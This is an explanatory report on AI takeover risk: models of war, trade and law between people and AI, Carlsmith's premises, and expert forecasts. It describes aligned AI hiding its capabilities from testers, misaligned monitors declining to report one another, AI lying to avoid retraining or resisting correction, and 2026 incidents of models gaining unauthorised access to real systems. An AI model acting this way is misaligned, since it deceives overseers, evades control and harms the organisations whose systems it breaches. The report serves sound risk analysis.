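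People need accurate capability tests to know when to stop an AI system. But a system that expects people to halt it if it seems capable gains by appearing weak, and Mohseni shows that this is true even of aligned systems that value continuing to operate. Suppose continuing is worth 100 to a system and testers catch 70% of attempts to hide abilities. Hiding then has an expected benefit of 30, so it is worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than that. Low scores are then weak evidence of low capability, and catching a system hiding its abilities doesn't show that it is misaligned. The result depends on the assumption that people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, so one remedy is to let capable systems continue if they meet other conditions.

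There will also be many versions of each system, and the ones that share least with people may spread fastest. Suppose that aligned versions leave people 10% of their resources, misaligned versions keep everything, and each version grows in proportion to what it keeps. If monitors catch half of the misaligned versions and take 30% of their resources, misaligned versions lose 15% on average, more than aligned versions give up, and die out. If monitors catch only 30% of them, the average loss falls to 9%, and misaligned versions take over. If the monitors are themselves AI systems, misaligned monitors won't report others, so the share caught falls as misaligned versions spread. If monitors would catch half when all of them are aligned, misaligned versions take over once they make up more than a third of the population.

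Developers choose which models to copy and customers choose which to use, so this process may be closer to breeding than to natural selection. Mohseni counts those choices as penalties too. These choices protect people only if developers and customers can tell which versions are misaligned and would give up some performance to avoid them. One caring system isn't enough either, because it would give resources away while less caring systems grew.

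### Whether human work would keep its value

The best economic argument for lasting peace is that people can be worth hiring even if AI systems do everything better. It relies on comparative advantage, the ability to do a task while giving up less than others would. Salib and Goldstein use the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300. Similarly, an AI searching for prime numbers might pay people to repair its servers because doing the work itself would take chips away from the search. The better it is at finding primes, the more it loses by using its chips for anything else, so rising ability could make human help more valuable.

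Trade can keep the peace only if the AI is short of something that people don't use up. People don't need chips to survive, so an AI that is short of chips can hire them and pay in food or medicine. But they do need energy, and an AI that is short of energy would save some by doing the work itself. Salib and Goldstein write that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". The economics writer Noah Smith argues that superhuman AI could leave most people with well-paid jobs, but he makes an exception for a world in which computing power can be made from energy.

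That exception seems likely to matter more with time. An AI that is short of chips has a reason to build more factories and data centres, which need energy and land. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might develop fusion and so have energy to spare. It would then be short of chips again and have a reason to use that energy to make more.

Mohseni accepts that comparative advantage makes people useful but argues that this isn't enough to maintain their standard of living. If human work adds 3% to an AI's output and people need 10% of its resources to live as well as before, the AI may still hire some of them, but it won't support everyone at that level. Workers who can replace one another also bid down their own pay. Only people who control something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as chip supplies, keep their leverage for long. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% who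 control such a resource stay better off than before AI until the AI is about 92% independent, even if it doesn't care about them. For everyone else to stay better off, the AI needs an alignment of 0.81 when it is only half independent, mainly because Mohseni assumes that they bargain from a weaker position and have more to lose from conflict.

Being useful doesn't guarantee safety. Horses could still pull loads after tractors and cars arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half. Unlike horses, people own property, make laws and can see what is coming, but a wage alone wouldn't protect them.

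### Living under a shared law

If people's work became worthless, they might still live on income from their property, as pensioners do. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that whether everyone accepts the same law matters more than whether AI systems share human values. The law would protect people's property best if AI systems also relied on it in their dealings with one another. A system that helped to seize people's shares and land would weaken the rules that protected its own property, and weaker AI systems might fear being next. The law would then protect people even if they had nothing to offer and no AI cared about them.

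However, AI systems could keep property law among themselves and exclude people from it. Human societies have often done this. European settlers in North America enforced contracts with each other while taking Indigenous land, and most of them didn't fear that their own farms would be taken too. Hanson's argument holds only if AI systems would find it hard, or too risky, to treat people's property differently from their own.

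Mohseni asks who would enforce the law once people had no leverage. If another AI enforced it, people would depend on how much that AI cared about them. If AI systems obeyed the law because of their own design, that would be a form of alignment. It might be much easier to achieve than getting AI systems to care about everything people value, because respecting property is a narrower aim. Hanson's proposal may therefore be most useful as a modest target for alignment, although people who owned little would need more than respect for their property.

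### Freedom for AI systems

A system that wants independence, and knows that people will retrain it for saying so, has a reason to lie. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving such systems legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals openly. It contrasts this with AI control, an approach associated with Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris that tries to stop misaligned agents from escaping or getting around safety measures. Barnett thinks strict control could lead to an escalating conflict, while freedom could build trust. Mohseni's result on hidden capability supports part of this argument, because systems have less reason to hide if people don't punish them for what they reveal.

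Barnett writes about agents that can't yet take over by force, but the freedoms would have to keep working after agents became much stronger. A system might be honest while it needs legal protection and stop once it doesn't. It is also unclear whether people could withdraw the freedoms. Salib and Goldstein say they could, because a frightening attack by AI systems would unite people in favour of overriding AI rights. That is comforting for people, but it makes the rights less reliable for an AI system, which might lose them because of what another system did. If people made the rights harder to withdraw, AI systems could rely on them more, but a mistake would be harder to undo.

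Barnett also argues that an AI system that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them, since satisfying them would take few of its resources. Mohseni agrees that this could be true if people care only about consumption and the AI's goals are limited. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI, and the AI may resist because correction threatens its goal. Suppose the AI expects to achieve its goal fully unless people correct it, and people give control a fifth of the weight in their welfare. If there is a 10% chance of correction, the AI needs an alignment of at least 0.33 to let people keep control. At a 50% chance, it needs 0.71. An AI must therefore be more aligned to accept more effective oversight. People who were content to live comfortably without any say would need less alignment from the AI, but they would be disenfranchised in Bales's sense.

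### Where the models differ

The models' conclusions differ partly because their measures of success differ. A superintelligence that taxes people heavily for a thousand years passes Thompson's test, because people keep enough to go on producing. It also avoids the war that Salib and Goldstein fear, but it fails Mohseni's test if people end up poorer than they were before AI. Thompson's results will therefore reassure people who mainly fear extinction more than they reassure people who want life to get better.

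They also differ on what the AI wants. Salib and Goldstein assume it wants things people can sell, and Thompson mostly assumes it wants what people produce. Both assumptions give the AI a reason to keep people alive and working. Mohseni's AI has a use for every resource, including those people live on, so it loses by leaving them any unless their help is worth more. Mohseni's argument would be much weaker if an AI's goals were limited, or if it could meet them without using anything people need. The argument would be stronger if training produced open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

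Trade and taxation keep the peace only if the AI values the future and expects to go on gaining from people. Mohseni assumes that the AI's independence from people will keep rising, which would end those gains. Salib and Goldstein think that people could stay useful for much longer than most expect, especially if the law slowed AI progress at the tasks people do best. Researchers could test this by tracking how much AI systems still depend on people for labour, chips and power. Benchmark scores can't settle the question, because a system might prove theorems that no mathematician can and still need people to maintain its power supply.

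## How likely experts think each outcome is

Models of war and trade show what would follow from certain assumptions, but not how likely those assumptions are, so people who want a probability have mostly asked experts to guess. The AI industry calls such a guess p(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people mean human extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people who both say 10% may therefore be predicting different things.

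### Four different probabilities

Humans could lose power through an AI takeover, but also through gradual replacement, an agreed handover, or a dictator with obedient machines. The chance that they are disempowered by any route must therefore be at least as high as the chance of takeover. Extinction is a separate outcome, because a takeover needn't kill everyone, and a person could use AI to create a deadly disease without any AI seeking power.

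Someone could consistently put the chance of takeover this century at 10%, disempowerment by any route at 30%, extinction at 3% and catastrophe from today's best model at 0.1%. The last estimate can be much lower than the others because it covers only one model over a few months. If each of twenty successive models had an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 10%.

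### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that misaligned, power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. The last two columns below follow from his figures:

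| Premise | Chance if the earlier premises hold | Chance that all hold so far | Chance that the argument first fails here |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand how power would help them | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 31% |
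| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 7% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% | 8% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. He was unsure of this estimate. His low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied with his mood between 1% and 10%. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the premises.

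As the last column shows, much of Carlsmith's original optimism came from the 48% of futures in which either nobody could build such systems by 2070 or nobody had a strong reason to. Events have since made those futures less likely. AI systems already out-argue elite debaters in typed conversation and find weaknesses in cryptography, and companies compete to sell agents that make and carry out plans. It is less clear how well present systems understand the uses of power, so the first premise isn't quite settled, but the 65% Carlsmith gave it now looks much too low. Treating the first two premises as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives an overall probability of about 10%.

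The evidence on the third premise is mixed. OpenAI's agents gathered access without permission, while newer Claude models no longer resort to blackmail in Anthropic's test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. A model that breaks into what it believes is a practice target isn't clearly seeking power. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises criticisms by the campaigner Nathan Calvin, who says Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the cause was the configuration and not misaligned goals, then walked the letter back.

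Anthropic's search for such cases also shows how easily a company can miss one. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR found the fourth, which dated from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

None of these incidents caused anywhere near the trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise. Carlsmith doubted that premise partly because he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings. Such accidents have now happened, and companies have responded to some extent. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety. No incident so far tests the last two premises, although Cotra judges that the July incident went more than halfway to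 a takeover.

### What the multiplication can get wrong

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can produce a misleadingly low estimate. People are reluctant to call anything more than 90% likely, and six steps at 90% each give 53%, while twelve give 28%. Someone who splits the same argument into more steps may therefore arrive at a lower estimate without any new evidence.

A second problem is that the steps are connected. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI systems prove hard to align, in which case Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises each have an 80% chance of being true. If alignment proves easy, each has a 10% chance. Each premise then has a 45% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 9%. But the chance that all three are true is 26%, because if one is true, alignment is probably hard and the others are probably true as well. The correct figures to multiply would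 be 45%, 72% and 79%, which are the chances of each premise given that the ones before it are true. Carlsmith's percentages are meant to be estimated this way, but he acknowledged that it is difficult to imagine having learned that the earlier premises were true.

To check for these biases, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only mildly reassuring, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version. He also pointed out that using few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. The objection is a good reason to distrust the exact figure, but it doesn't show what the right figure is.

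Carlsmith's estimate also excludes cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people, and cases in which misaligned systems cause a catastrophe without seeking power. It includes gradual disempowerment only if misaligned systems bring it about by seeking power. If people had a 10% chance of losing power gradually in futures without a takeover, the total would rise from 5% to 14.5%. If the 10% were replaced with the AI Futures Project's range for a company chief becoming dictator, the total would be between 7% and 24%. These calculations mix estimates with different dates and assumptions, but they show how much a figure for takeover can understate the chance of disempowerment. Carlsmith called his figure a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true.

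### What AI researchers said in 2023

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey took place in autumn 2023, so it records opinion from before today's agents existed. Random groups of respondents got different versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

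| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the version, 41% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

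The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with medians of 5% and 10%. Mentioning a specific cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. Answers about timing were even more sensitive to wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about every occupation instead, they gave the same chance by 2116.

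All three versions combine extinction with disempowerment, so the answers don't show how many respondents expected people to survive but be disempowered. A question about what at least some leading AI systems would be like in 2043 addresses takeover more directly. Of eleven traits, "take actions to attain power" was the only one the median respondent thought less likely than not. OpenAI's agents arguably did this on a small scale in July 2026.

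Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the extinction question was framed. It also reports critics' complaint that speculative scenarios distract from present harms such as discrimination and lost privacy. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting. The survey shows that concern about extinction or disempowerment was common among ordinary AI researchers by 2023, but the 5% figure depends too much on the question's wording to measure the risk.

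### Specialists and professional forecasters

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI specialists gave a median 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events in forecasting contests, gave a median of 2.1%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a newer survey, from May and June 2026, which asked specialists about a catastrophe of the same size under two assumptions about progress. In the slow case, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid case, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median expert's answers were:

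| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Carlsmith's fourth premise depends on much the same question.

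The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, slightly above the median expert's 62% and double the 35% given by the median member of the public. The 2022 disagreement between superforecasters and experts was about a far larger disaster, for which nobody has a track record. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years. Experts know more about the technology, but people who already fear AI are more likely to make its dangers their career. Carlsmith said that he and the people he talked to most were heavily selected in this way. Readers therefore have little reason to treat either the superforecasters' 2% or the experts' 12% as the neutral answer.

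Deaths are also a poor measure of lost power. If an AI system took control of every government without bloodshed, it would not count as a catastrophe in these surveys. An AI-caused disaster that killed a billion people would count, even if the survivors kept control of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about democracy comes closer to measuring people losing power to other people. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance that at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 at roughly 25%.

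*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, covers loss of control. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who directs the institute's work on AI security, says respondents are very confident that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, and a sizable minority fear very harmful consequences. Operating outside human control could include an agent evading its operators for a week, so this isn't a forecast of takeover. The sample is small, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey (Tkeshelashvili, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*).

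### The risk from present systems

AI companies describe the risk from their own models in words, which are hard to compare with these percentages. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions by the company's models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low", because the incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

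In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the reasoning behind the new rating and agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July 2026 was probably low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because alignment training or safeguards had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

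The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that its comments didn't change their conclusions.

A judgement based on a model's limited capability has to be made again as models become more capable. By September, METR (2026) was testing Claude Mythos 5.2 and found it substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Fable 5.1 had itself come out after July. METR thought, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, so it may still have been too limited to cause a catastrophe. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure, which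 makes reassessment harder. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own argument that capabilities and behaviour could change suddenly with scale.

The July judgement doesn't cover other companies either, including OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face that month. Cotra describes the science of loss of control as "nascent" and thinks it's hard to say confidently how high the risk could be, even over a few months. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made the models safer or only better at the tests.

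### Cooperative outcomes

Forecasters have paid much less attention to whether people and AI systems might share power peacefully. Carlsmith discusses compromises with misaligned systems that people can't fully defeat, but gives them no probability. He thinks the situation would already be dire by then and doubts such arrangements would last. About half of the 95% left over from his estimate consists of futures in which people can't build the dangerous systems or have no strong reason to, so the 95% isn't a forecast of cooperation. The 8% in which AI systems do enormous damage without disempowering everyone might include some truces, but it would also include outright human victories.

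Grace and colleagues asked about good outcomes as well as bad ones. Assuming that machines eventually outperform people at every task, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad, and 64% gave at least some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad ones. The question didn't distinguish between the ways an extremely good future might come about, which include obedient machines, a fair bargain with independent ones, and handing power to a benevolent system. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to ask about the benefits of AI in its next survey. Even very high forecasts of those benefits wouldn't show who would be in charge, because people could get new medicines and higher incomes from AI systems they fully controlled or from ones that had taken over.
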